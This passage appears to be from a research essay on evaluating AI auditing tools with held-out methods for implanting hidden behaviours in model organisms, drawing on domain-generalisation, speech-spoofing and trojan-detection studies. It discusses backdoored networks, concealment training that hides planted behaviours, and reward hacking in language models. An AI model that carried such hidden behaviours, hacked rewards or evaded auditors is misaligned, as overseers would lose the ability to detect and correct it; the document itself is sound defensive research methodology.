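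Suppose that every method in P leaves a signature s that reveals the behaviour. One tool infers the behaviour from s, and another detects it directly. Both give the same answer for every organism from P, so they have the same R_P, and testing on a sample of any size from P cannot distinguish them. If organisms from Q lack s, only the tool that relies on s fails on them.

Many real tools would probably rely only partly on the signature. A tool might, for example, name the behaviour in 80 per cent of organisms with s but in only 30 per cent of those without it. Testing it on ten thousand new organisms from P would still give a success rate of about 80 per cent, whereas a few dozen from Q would be enough to show the lower rate.

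This works only if Q lacks the signature. If developers hold out one of five implant methods, the test can't show whether a tool relies on a signature that all five leave. For example, if every method adds a LoRA adapter to a finished model, a tool can rely on some trace of that step and still pass, whichever method the developers hold out.

### Leaving out one domain at a time

In image recognition, researchers call each source of data a domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a standard set of tests on unseen domains. One of its seven datasets, PACS, contains art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz train a classifier on three of these domains and test it on the fourth, repeating this until they have tested on every domain.

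The result depends heavily on which domain researchers leave out. With ordinary training, accuracy on PACS was 97.8 per cent on photographs but 78.0 per cent on cartoons. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, it ranged from 63.3 to 97.6 per cent, so someone who tested on only one collection could have reported either extreme as the classifier's ability to generalise. The figures also do not show whether accuracy is lower on a domain because it is unlike the others or because it is harder to classify.

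Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training domains, with eight published algorithms designed for unseen domains. After training 45,900 networks, they found that none of the algorithms improved on ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Their version of ordinary training also beat the specialised algorithms' published results. They suspect this was because they used a larger network, altered the training images more heavily and tuned carefully. An auditing tool can therefore seem to generalise better than its rivals just because its developers put more work into it.

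Every developer also has to choose settings, and the test domain is by definition unavailable for this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing:

- **Familiar sample.** Set aside some data from each training domain, and choose the settings that do best on it.
- **Leave one out.** Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the missing domains on average.
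- **Oracle.** Choose the settings that do best on data from the test domain itself. The researchers allowed 20 looks at these data, and they do not consider the result a valid benchmark score.

The table shows the resulting accuracy on unseen domains for ordinary training and for invariant risk minimisation, an algorithm designed to find features that have the same relation to the answer in every domain. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour helps predict the answer in some domains but is misleading in another.

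| How developers choose settings | Colored MNIST: ordinary training | Colored MNIST: invariant risk minimisation | All seven datasets: ordinary training | All seven datasets: invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar sample | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

On Colored MNIST, the specialised algorithm looks useless when developers choose its settings on familiar data, but nearly twelve points better than ordinary training when they choose them on the test domain. An algorithm's result can therefore depend on whether its developers had access to the test data. Similarly, an implant method is no longer held out once the developers of an auditing tool use results on it to choose between variants of the tool. Shenoy and colleagues came close to this when they chose the training categories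 for their introspection adapter partly based on its results on the test models.

Choosing settings by leaving out one training domain at a time did worse than choosing them on a sample from the training domains, even though it more closely resembles testing on an unseen domain. For ordinary training, about four fifths of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. That dataset has only three domains, so each trial classifier was trained on one domain and tested on another, and the result may have been a poor guide to performance on the third. Developers with only two or three implant methods could have the same problem if they chose settings by leaving out one method at a time.

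### Speech spoofing

Some banks and other services recognise customers by voice, and fraudsters can try to fool these systems with artificial speech. In the ASVspoof challenges, teams build detectors, called countermeasures, to tell genuine speech from fake. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports on the third challenge.

For attacks that send artificial speech directly into the system, the organisers used 17 speech synthesis and voice conversion systems. Teams received examples from six of them for training and development. The final evaluation used the other eleven and two of the six known ones. According to *ASVspoof 2019: Future Horizons in Spoofed and Fake Audio Detection* (2019), none of the 48 evaluation speakers appear in the training or development set. The known attacks therefore serve as a control. If a detector does worse on the unknown attacks in the evaluation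 set than on the known ones, the new voices cannot be the reason.

Nautsch and colleagues divided the attacks further. A system of this kind has an acoustic model, which works out what the speech should sound like, and a waveform generator, which produces the audio. In "varied" attacks, one of the two components had appeared in the training attacks, and in wholly unknown attacks neither had. The five best entries did about as well on wholly unknown attacks as on known ones, or even better, although one would expect the wholly unknown attacks to be the hardest to detect. Their results varied most on the varied attacks.

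Most of this variation came from one attack, A17, which converts one person's voice into another's by modifying the waveform directly. The organisers scored each countermeasure from 0 to 1, where lower is better and 1 means that the countermeasure is no help at all. The best countermeasure with a single detector scored 0.16 overall but 0.99 on A17. The best one that combined several detectors scored 0.07 overall and 0.44 on A17. A perfect detector would have scored 0.42 on A17, because the score includes errors by the voice recognition system behind the detector. The best entry therefore generalised almost perfectly to A17, despite its higher score there.

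Nautsch and colleagues consider two explanations for the good results on wholly unknown attacks: these attacks may leave artefacts similar to those of the known attacks, or the varied attacks may be peculiar in some way. If the artefacts are similar, success on an unknown attack does not show that a detector has stopped relying on them. Likewise, if a new implant method left the old signature, passing a test on it would not show that an auditing tool had stopped relying on that signature.

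Another part of the challenge, in which the attacker plays a recording of a person's voice to the microphone, gives a clearer example of a hidden dependence. The organisers simulated the rooms and equipment. No room or attack configuration appeared in more than one of the training, development and evaluation sets, but all three sets came from the same simulation. The organisers also hid some real recordings, made in three rooms, in the evaluation data but did not count them in the ranking.

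The five best single detectors had equal error rates between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent on simulated attacks, but between 20 and 41 per cent on the real recordings. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. One of the organisers' simple baseline detectors had a rate of 11.0 per cent on simulated attacks, far worse than those five, but its rate of 12.7 per cent on real recordings was better than all of theirs.

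Testing in new simulated rooms did not reveal the detectors' weakness on real recordings, because the new rooms were in effect another sample from the same distribution. Nautsch and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the simulation or could not handle background noise, which only the real recordings contained. They expected the next challenge in 2021, and plans for later challenges included noise, telephone coding and a wider range of attacks.

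### When the unseen data are too familiar

ImageNet-C tests whether image classifiers cope with damaged pictures. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Developers try to prepare their classifiers by randomly altering the training images, which is called augmentation. Researchers leave the test corruptions out of the augmentation so that a classifier can't simply learn them.

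*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that excluding a corruption from training is not enough, because the training augmentations can still resemble it. Classifiers were trained with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested on motion-blurred images. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes helped a lot. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies look much like motion blur when overlaid.

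To measure such similarity, the researchers had a neural network convert each transformation into a list of numbers, f, that describes its average effect on images. They then defined the distance between an augmentation scheme A and a corruption c as

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

which is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest of the sampled augmentations. They used the closest one because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

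Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark. They made 30 new corruptions and selected the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, while keeping an ordinary classifier's average error about the same. The table shows the error of this classifier and of some others trained with special augmentation.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary classifier, ImageNet-C | Gain over ordinary classifier, dissimilar corruptions |
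|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix, which layers several common transformations, kept more than half. The two had looked equally good on ImageNet-C, so a developer could not have used those results to choose between them.

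The researchers also showed that the new corruptions were not just harder. The ordinary classifier did no worse on them, and five other robust classifiers that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, with changes in error between −3.4 and +1.1 points. Without such controls, a lower score on unseen data could simply mean that the new test was harder, and the same is true of a transfer gap in an auditing tool.

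Similarity does not fully explain the results. Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints the training images in different artistic styles, also did worse on the new benchmark even though it resembles none of the corruptions. The distance measure also failed on one of the new kinds of noise. It rated this noise as very different from impulse noise, although the two are alike in concept and every augmentation scheme considerably reduced the error on the new noise. The average over ten corruptions depended heavily on this noise and a checkerboard pattern. Without those two, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been hardly better than ordinary training.

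Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers need to hold out corruption types as well as images. Fifteen types are a tiny dataset, however many photographs each one is applied to. The more important lesson for the fourth premise is that removing a method by name does not make it unseen, because an auditing tool could have learned to recognise a held-out implant method from a small share of development models whose training left similar marks.

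### Detectors of trojaned networks

The closest precedent for testing an auditing tool is research on trojans, or backdoors. A trojaned network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. For instance, a traffic-sign classifier might read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever there is a sticker on it. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector on networks they had trojaned themselves, much as Shenoy and colleagues later trained an adapter on model organisms.

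For each task, they trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 trojaned ones. They varied the trojans by sampling the elements of

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

where x is a normal input, m marks where the trigger goes, t is its pattern, and α is its transparency. They also varied the wrong answer that the trigger should produce and the share of trojaned examples in the training data. The detector sends ten inputs to a network and decides from the outputs whether the network is clean. The researchers optimised those ten inputs along with the detector.

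All the trojans in the detector's training set came from data poisoning, in which the researchers added examples that paired the trigger with the wrong answer. They then tested the detector on two other implant methods. A parameter attack starts from a finished network, computes a trigger that suits it, reconstructs some plausible inputs and retrains the network on them. A latent attack plants a trojan that stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the network for a particular task. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the detector rates a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Chance is 50 per cent. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small colour pictures.

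| New element in the test | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None, trigger in a small patch | 99.77% | 91.95% |
| None, trigger blended into the whole image | 99.99% | 95.45% |
| Five new trigger shapes | 96.73–99.93% | 89.38–97.57% |
| New aim: shift every answer to the next class | 99.95% | 98.62% |
| New implant method: parameter attack | 99.99% | 98.87% |
| New implant method: latent attack | 99.07% | 92.78% |

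There is almost no transfer gap. The latent attack is an especially fair test because Xu and colleagues first proposed their detector before other researchers published the attack, so they could not have designed the detector for it. Variety in the training set seems to have mattered, since a version of the detector trained only on clean networks did no better than chance in three of the four tests on new implant methods.

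This is good evidence that a tool trained on one implant method need not depend on that method. However, the detector only had to classify networks as trojaned or clean, so any trace of alteration shared by the methods would have been enough, whereas an investigator agent has to identify the behaviour. The new methods also resemble data poisoning more than their names suggest, because they too retrain the network to respond to a small visual trigger. When the type of network changed instead of the implant method, the AUC was lower, between 81 and 90 per cent, on a harder task with photographs of cats and dogs. That test used far fewer training networks, so the two results are not directly comparable.

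From 2020, a US intelligence research agency ran TrojAI, a programme in which teams submitted detectors for successive rounds of clean and trojaned models, starting with image classifiers and eventually including large language models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that techniques that worked for one kind of AI often failed for another and took a great deal of work to adapt. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

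One of TrojAI's two main approaches looked for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, and its signal faded in large models. The other, trigger inversion, looks for the misbehaviour itself by working backwards to an input that activates the trojan. It was arguably more successful, especially as models grew. But these comparisons varied model size and task type, so they do not show how well either approach would work if only the implant method changed.

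### Evidence that reusing a test set does little harm

In theory, developers who reuse a test can overfit to it, though some well-known results seem to suggest that they worry about this too much. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that reusing test data, on the face of it, invalidates the statistical guarantee of the holdout method. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst uses the held-out data to check which variables are related to the answer, then tests the finished classifier on the same data, which makes the classifier look better than it is. One remedy is to add a little random noise to each result before the analyst sees it.

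In practice, researchers have found much less overfitting to reused test sets than they feared. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, whose original test set the field had used for years to select models. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 per cent for a broad range of classifiers, but it fell less for newer classifiers, which had had the most opportunity to overfit to the old test set. The researchers concluded that repeated use of the old test set was probably not the cause of the drop.

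The same researchers obtained a similar result in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test images by closely following the original procedure, but the classifiers' accuracy still fell significantly. The ranking of the classifiers by accuracy hardly changed, and each percentage point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new set.

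Competitions on the website Kaggle give similar evidence. Teams can check their entries repeatedly against a public leaderboard, but the final ranking uses private data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that Roelofs and colleagues found the public ranking predicted the private one remarkably well, even with thousands of teams. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) also found no substantial overfitting in six competitions where entrants used the same validation data many times. It suggests that the leaderboard may have helped, because a drop in their leaderboard score would have warned entrants that they were overfitting.

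*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) is a little less reassuring about tuning than earlier work. It measured how often further tuning picked settings that looked better in validation but did worse on new data, and found this in about 40 per cent of searches for good settings. Testing each candidate on many splits of the data, instead of one, reduced the problem substantially.

These studies of reuse concern luck in a particular sample, the term E in the earlier model of a tool's score. They are not evidence that F, the help from a signature, is small, because the private data in a Kaggle competition normally come from the same source as the public data. The drops in accuracy on newly collected images are more relevant to a change of distribution. The classifiers lost several points even when the original conditions were carefully reproduced as far as possible, so an auditing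 tool could well lose more when the implant method is deliberately changed.

The stable rankings may offer limited reassurance to a developer who only wants to know which tool is best. Rankings seem to hold when the new data closely resemble the old, and to change when a shift removes a cue that some methods relied on more than others. Patch Gaussian fell from fifth to last among the seven augmentation schemes that Mintun and colleagues tested, and the leading replay detectors fell behind a simple baseline.

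Luck also matters when testing auditing tools. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have thousands of test images, while AuditBench has 56 models and only 14 behaviours. Mintun and colleagues argue that vision researchers could neglect a separate test set only because their datasets were so large and broad.

### Where the comparison with implant methods strains

The same reasoning applies directly to auditing tools. An implant method is a source of examples, like a speech synthesiser or a photo collection, and its signature is a cue that may disappear when the source changes. If a tool does much worse on an unseen method, and controls show that the new models are not harder to audit, then the tool depended on something the new method lacks. If it does equally well, this shows only that the tool does not depend on any cue missing from the new models.

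It is harder to put a number on how well a tool generalises. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that leaving out one domain at a time assumes a "meta-distribution", a population from which both the training and the test domains come. If M were such a population of implant methods, the quantity of interest would be

R_M(f) = E_m∼M [ R_P(m)(f) ]

where P(m) is the distribution of organisms that method m produces. With k held-out methods drawn at random, the standard error of the estimate is at least about σ/√k, where σ is how much the tool's true score varies between methods. If σ is 20 percentage points, one held-out method leaves an uncertainty of about 20 points and four leave about 10. Making more organisms with the same methods does not reduce this.

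The small number of methods is not unusual, since PACS has only four domains. But each PACS domain contains many images, while a benchmark of model organisms may have only a dozen or so models per method, because someone has to train and check each one.

A deeper difficulty is that implant methods have no natural population to sample from. Fraudsters choose from existing speech synthesisers, so the organisers of a spoofing challenge can at least try to sample what real attackers use. Researchers invented implant methods as convenient ways to make test models, and there is no reason to think that behaviours which commercial models pick up by accident come from the same distribution. A tool's average success on held-out methods therefore does not estimate its success on a wider class of models.

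The boundary between one implant method and the next is also unclear. A blur and a colour shift are separate operations, and Mintun and colleagues could calculate how far apart they were. An implant method combines several choices, and there seems to be no comparable way to measure the distance between two methods. Counting the components they share is a poor substitute, since in the spoofing results sharing a component did not make an attack easier to detect. Even methods with the same label can give different results. Szablewski and colleagues trained all their students on transcripts, yet some were much easier to audit than others.

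## Designing a test with held-out implant methods

Test designers can rank changes to an implant method by how much of the training procedure they replace. This orders the changed methods by how far they are from the ones used to develop the tool, although nobody has a way to measure the distance between two methods.

| Rung | What changes | What a tool's failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The order of the data and other chance events in training, or the particular examples drawn from the same generator | The tool memorised individual models |
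| Data generator | The language model, prompts or source texts behind the planting data | The tool relies on the wording or style of the old data |
| Training objective | For example, DPO in place of SFT | The tool relies on how the old objective alters a model |
| Stage of training | Planting during ordinary training instead of afterwards | The tool relies on traces of a separate final step |
| Reinforcement learning without demonstrations | A reward takes the place of examples | The tool relies on something that all demonstrated or described behaviours share |

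The first rung mainly measures the ordinary variation between models trained on the same task with the same recipe. For 90 of their language tasks, Boëlle and colleagues split the data in half and trained one model on each half. They put one model from each pair in the adapter's training set and the other in the test set, so the two shared a task and a recipe but no examples. A fall in score on a higher rung means little unless it exceeds this variation.

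On the second rung, the likely causes of failure are stock phrases and habits of style. Shenoy and colleagues tried to remove such cues from their training organisms by rewriting answers that openly stated the model's rule and adding examples with the wrong trigger and no planted behaviour. But developers can only remove the cues they think of, so a new generator is still a useful test. It is not necessarily an easy test, since among the distilled students of Szablewski and colleagues, changing only the model that wrote the transcripts changed oracle accuracy about fivefold. The ladder therefore ranks methods by how researchers build them, and scores need not fall steadily from one rung to the next.

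AuditBench gives some idea of how much a change of objective can matter, although it varied the objective of the concealment training, not the planting. The gains that Boëlle and colleagues report from their mixtures imply that the ordinary adapter was correct on transcript-trained models about 18 per cent of the time with SFT concealment and 17 per cent with KTO, and on document-trained models about 19 and 8 per cent of the time. The score was therefore nearly the same under both objectives for transcript-trained models but fell by more than half under KTO for document-trained ones, so a tool can pass a rung with one kind of data and fail it with another. These figures are for the Qwen versions of the models, in which the KTO adapters also had twice the rank of the SFT ones (128 against 64). Small differences like this can easily slip into a test that is supposed to change only one thing.

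A failure on the fourth rung is harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier in training a behaviour is planted, the harder it will be to detect, because it becomes more entangled with everything else the model learns. If they are right, a tool could fail here even if it never relied on the traces of a separate final step. Their own integrated organisms cover only the DPO stage, and they say that planting behaviours during pre-training, the earlier SFT stage or reinforcement learning might leave quite different signatures.

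### Behaviour that nobody demonstrated

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. On the top rung of the ladder, researchers set up a flawed reward instead of writing examples of the behaviour. The model then discovers how to exploit the flaw, which is known as reward hacking.

There is evidence that reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two models from the same family, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds much more reward hacking in R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning. A test designer would also want to know that the behaviour came from the training they applied themselves. For this reason, the experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) start from Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which belong to the last generation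 of models before reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers became standard. A newer model might already have learned to exploit rewards, and this could hide or distort the effects of the new training.

Reward hacking can also come from a method lower on the ladder. Despite its title, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses models that were fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. The behaviour is therefore a good candidate for a test that covers the whole ladder, since researchers can plant it with examples or let it emerge.

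On the top rung, the designer loses some control over what the model learns. The model may find a different flaw from the intended one, or pick up other habits, so the designer has to study the finished model before saying what an auditor ought to find. Boëlle and colleagues expect the change from SFT to reinforcement learning to remain challenging for their adapter, but they did not test it.

The top rung combines a new objective, new data and usually a new stage of training. If a tool fails there, researchers need its results on the lower rungs to find out which of these changes mattered.

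### Crossing behaviours with methods

If each method plants a different behaviour, nobody can tell a difficult method from a difficult behaviour. A crossed design avoids this by planting every behaviour with every method:

1. Choose a set of behaviours and a set of implant methods, and divide each set into a development part and a test part.
2. Train an organism for every combination of behaviour and method.
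3. Check that the organisms show each behaviour about equally often under all the methods.
4. Give the tool's developers only the organisms that combine a development behaviour with a development method, and seal the rest.
5. Once the developers have frozen the tool, run it on the sealed organisms.

The result is a grid with four parts. The designer should add some newly trained models to the first part, so that the tool is not tested on the same models used to develop it.

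| | Development methods | Held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Development behaviours** | Only the individual models are new | The method is new |
| **Test behaviours** | The behaviour is new | Both are new |

The best comparison is along the bottom row, between familiar and held-out methods for behaviours that the developers never saw. The top row is less reliable because a tool may have learned which behaviours were in the development set. When the evidence in an unfamiliar model is weak, the tool could guess from that list and still be right quite often, which would hide part of the drop in performance.

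Existing collections have only some of these features. AuditBench plants each behaviour with each method, but both methods were used in developing the tools. Szablewski and colleagues also matched behaviour strength, but did not develop a tool on some of the methods and test it on the others.

### Checking the organisms first

Any auditing tool will look bad on an organism that barely shows its behaviour, and published organisms do not always show their labelled behaviour strongly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 of AuditBench's Qwen organisms against preregistered criteria. An organism had to show its behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase over the ordinary Qwen model also had to be above 20 percentage points. Only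 seven of the 13 passed. If the researchers had scored their auditing technique on all 13, they could not have told whether it missed a behaviour because the technique failed or because the organism barely showed the behaviour.

In the training set for the introspection adapter, Shenoy and colleagues similarly found that some of their organisms with rare quirks never showed the quirk when tested. Leaving these organisms out made little difference to the finished adapter, so they kept them. Such an organism would be a much bigger problem in a test set, because the tool would lose marks for failing to find a behaviour that may not be there.

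A minimum standard does not ensure that organisms are matched in strength, because one that shows a behaviour 55 per cent of the time and one that shows it 95 per cent of the time would both pass the check. Wang and colleagues trained many versions of their medical organisms with different settings, then kept those that showed the bias often enough when the trigger was present and rarely enough when it was absent. A designer could pick versions of similar strength for each method from a large pool like this.

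Blending an organism with its parent allows finer adjustment after training. In one of Wang and colleagues' organisms with an age bias, reducing the planted model's share to 0.8 left the bias as frequent as before, at roughly three quarters of the trigger questions. The bias fell below their threshold only when the share was 0.6 or less. But blending also brings the rest of the model closer to its parent, so a designer who blended only the organisms from one method would add a step to that method's recipe.

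When a behaviour fails the check under one method, the designer has to drop it for every method, or the two columns will no longer contain the same behaviours. The designer also has to do this before anyone runs the tool, because afterwards it is too easy to find fault with the organisms that the tool got wrong.

### What has to be frozen

Freezing the tool means fixing everything that affects its score: its weights and settings, the prompts, the investigator agent, the number of guesses, and the judge that marks them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator agent never called the plain text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. If an agent like that fails on a held-out method, the tool may still have been able to find the behaviour. The testers should therefore also score the tool's raw output, as Wang and colleagues did for the Jacobian lens, to see whether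 it contained evidence the agent could have used.

Developers can repair the tool after seeing it fail, but they then need another sealed method to test the repaired version.

### Rotation, and why publication ends a holdout

When only a few methods are available, locking some of them away may seem wasteful. Developers can instead use leave-one-method-out rotation, which works like the tests that leave out one kind of picture at a time. With five methods, they build the tool five times, each time holding out a different method for testing, and get five results instead of one or two.

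Rotating the held-out method only works if the developers can start afresh each round. They can do this with an introspection adapter, since a training script produces it from a list of model organisms. A person who tunes settings by hand can't start afresh, because they remember what worked on the method that is now held out. An AI agent that tunes tools can start each round with no memory of the last, but its underlying model may have been trained on text about the methods.

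Another drawback is that none of the five versions is quite the tool that people will use. The developers will probably build the final version on all five methods, which leaves no unfamiliar method to test it on. They may also repeat the whole rotation several times, changing the tool's design whenever the average result is disappointing, and so fit the design to all five methods. Rotation is therefore better suited to development, when it can reveal a fragile design in time to change it. A sealed method gives better evidence about the finished tool.

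A training method stays held out only until someone publishes it, because others can then readily reuse it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how to transfer beliefs between versions of a model, rebuilt AuditBench's two-stage training, using documents for four of its behaviours and copying the behaviour descriptions word for word. Even PRISM-4 reappears in the documents. Boëlle and colleagues likewise trained their adapter on 520 Qwen organisms that Shenoy and colleagues had released. Both are sensible uses of public material, but each such reuse may leave another tool or model with traces of a method that someone else hopes to use as a test.

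A published method stops being held out once its results influence a tool's design, even if the developers never train on it. For example, they might read that steering does poorly on integrated organisms and choose activation oracles instead. Whether a method is held out therefore depends on the tool. Integrated DPO played no part in the design of earlier tools, but Szablewski and colleagues have since released their models, data and code, so developers of a new tool would have to show that they had not used any of it.

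Outsiders cannot check a secret training recipe for mistakes like the misplaced user messages in AuditBench's first KTO data. The organisers could deposit the recipe with a third party before testing, publish it with the results, and use a different method for the next test.

### When the held-out method is simply harder

With T for a tool's average score over the same behaviours, the transfer gap is

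G = T_familiar − T_held-out

Behaviours planted by the held-out method may be harder for any tool to find, so a large gap does not prove that the tool had become fitted to the familiar methods. Matching behaviour strength removes only part of this problem. Wang and colleagues show a pair of cake organisms that express their false beliefs equally often, although one repeats itself in ordinary conversation and the other answers normally. In their medical organisms, an auditor limited to questioning tended to be better at finding the bias when the model openly mentioned it more often in its reasoning (rank correlation +0.79). Two methods could produce models that are equally biased but differ in whether they talk about the bias.

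One correction uses a reference tool that nobody has tuned on any organism. If the held-out method is harder in general, the reference should do worse on it too. With R for the reference's score, the corrected gap is

G_corrected = (T_familiar − T_held-out) − (R_familiar − R_held-out)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Familiar methods | Held-out method | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned tool | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
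| Untuned reference | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Corrected gap | | | 20 points |

The reference tool loses 10 points, so the correction attributes 10 of the tuned tool's 30 lost points to difficulty and leaves 20 that may be due to fitting. This assumes that extra difficulty lowers both tools' scores by the same number of points, but it is just as reasonable to assume that it lowers them by the same proportion. The reference tool loses 22 per cent of its score, and an equal proportional loss would bring the tuned tool down to about 54 per cent, leaving 14 points that may be due to fitting. Neither assumption is obviously right, so it is best to publish all four scores along with the corrected gap.

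AuditBench's results allow a rough calculation of this kind, with the chat-only agent as the reference. On document-trained models, the white-box tools were 6.7 points above chat alone with SFT concealment, the familiar kind, and 3.5 points below it with KTO, so the corrected gap is 10.2 points. On transcript-trained models, the gap is only about 3 to 5 points. Both figures are probably too large, because the SFT results include the development models.

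The correction is also less reliable when the reference works differently from the tool being tested. If KTO mainly makes activations harder to read, the chat-only agent will be unaffected, and the correction will wrongly count the added difficulty as fitting. A logit lens with standard settings would be a better reference for a tuned logit lens.

### A twin developed with access

The other correction is to build a twin. This is a second version of the tool, with the same design and the same amount of development work, whose developers do have access to organisms from the held-out method. Both versions then face fresh organisms made with that method, and the difference in their scores is

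G_twin = T_twin,held-out − T_held-out

In the invented example, suppose the twin scores 55 per cent on the held-out method, where the original scores 40. Familiarity with the method is then worth 15 points. The other 15 points of the original's 30-point fall would be difficulty that this kind of tool cannot overcome even with practice. The estimate from the reference tool was only 10 points of difficulty, and the extra 5 could be difficulty specific to this kind of tool.

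AuditBench leaves open whether its white-box tools found little in KTO models because they had not been tuned on such models. A twin set of tools, tuned on KTO models, would have helped answer this. If it had found just as little, Sheshadri and colleagues could have ruled out lack of tuning as the cause.

The twin's development set should be the same size as the original's, with organisms from the held-out method replacing some of the others. Otherwise the twin might do better only because it had more material. Its developers also have to work separately from the original team, so that the original team learns nothing about the held-out method. Keeping them separate is fairly simple when a script trains the tool, but much harder when the tool is the product of months of human judgement.

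The twin's developers may have fitted it to the held-out method's signature, just as the original team may have fitted their tool to those of familiar methods. Part of the twin's advantage would then come from a new shortcut rather than a better ability to find the behaviour. Its advantage therefore measures how much a tool gains from access to a method, which may be more than the original tool lost by relying on the old signatures.

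### Scores too low or too high to compare

Both corrections become unreliable when scores are close to zero. Suppose the reference in the invented example had scored 8 per cent on familiar methods and 5 per cent on the held-out one. Even if the held-out organisms were far harder to audit, the correction would subtract only 3 points and leave 27, because the reference's score could have fallen by at most 8 points.

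A tool that finds almost nothing may also improve without its score rising much. On document-trained models with KTO concealment, the ordinary adapter that Boëlle and colleagues trained did hardly better than no adapter. Training on mixtures raised its score by 5.1 and 7.3 points on the two groups of transcript-trained models, but by less than half a point on the document-trained ones. Given how low the scores were, this small gain doesn't show that mixtures are no help against this kind of training. The researchers suspect that these document-trained models are too different from the models in the training set.

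Scores near the top of the scale produce the opposite error. A tool that finds every behaviour under familiar methods may be able to lose much of its ability before its score falls. Designers can reduce both errors by choosing behaviours on which the tool and its reference both score near the middle of the scale under familiar methods. If scores are too low, they can also make the task easier, for instance by asking the tool to pick the planted behaviour from a list of twenty, where guessing would score 5 per cent on average.

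### Harmless controls

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so an agent that always reports a problem never raises a false alarm. False alarms matter in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), where an agent has to decide whether a customer has used a company's fine-tuning service to make a harmful model. The paper therefore tests the agent on five harmless fine-tuned models as well as eight harmful ones.

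Harmless controls also help show whether a tool is responding to the hidden behaviour or to the alteration marks left by the implant method. If researchers use the same method to train a model that has no hidden behaviour, this control will carry the method's marks too, and a tool that responds to them will wrongly report a problem. Researchers can check for this with controls made by the familiar methods before anyone opens the sealed ones.

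The simplest control uses ordinary data in place of the data that plants the behaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trained one set of adapters only on examples of reward hacking and a control set only on Alpaca's everyday instructions. It then trained a monitor to tell the two sets apart from their activations, and tested it on adapters whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent reward hacking. Because both sets were fine-tuned, the monitor could not separate them by detecting fine-tuning alone. But the two datasets also differ in style and subject, so the monitor could still have learned to recognise the dataset rather than reward hacking.

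A closer control uses data that resemble the data used to plant the behaviour in everything except the harm. Egler and colleagues included one such pair of datasets. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but training on insecure code written for educational purposes does not. A tool that flags both models has probably detected the insecure code rather than the misalignment.

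Controls trained on everyday instructions cannot expose a tool that depends on content leaks. They have no unusual subject to leak, so the tool finds nothing and appears to pass. Researchers also need controls that have learned about the subject without acquiring the behaviour. For a model that flatters its users, researchers could train the control on documents in which evaluators look for flattery and find none. They would then have to check that this training had not made the control flatter users. If it had not, and the tool still reports flattery, the tool is detecting the subject of the training data.

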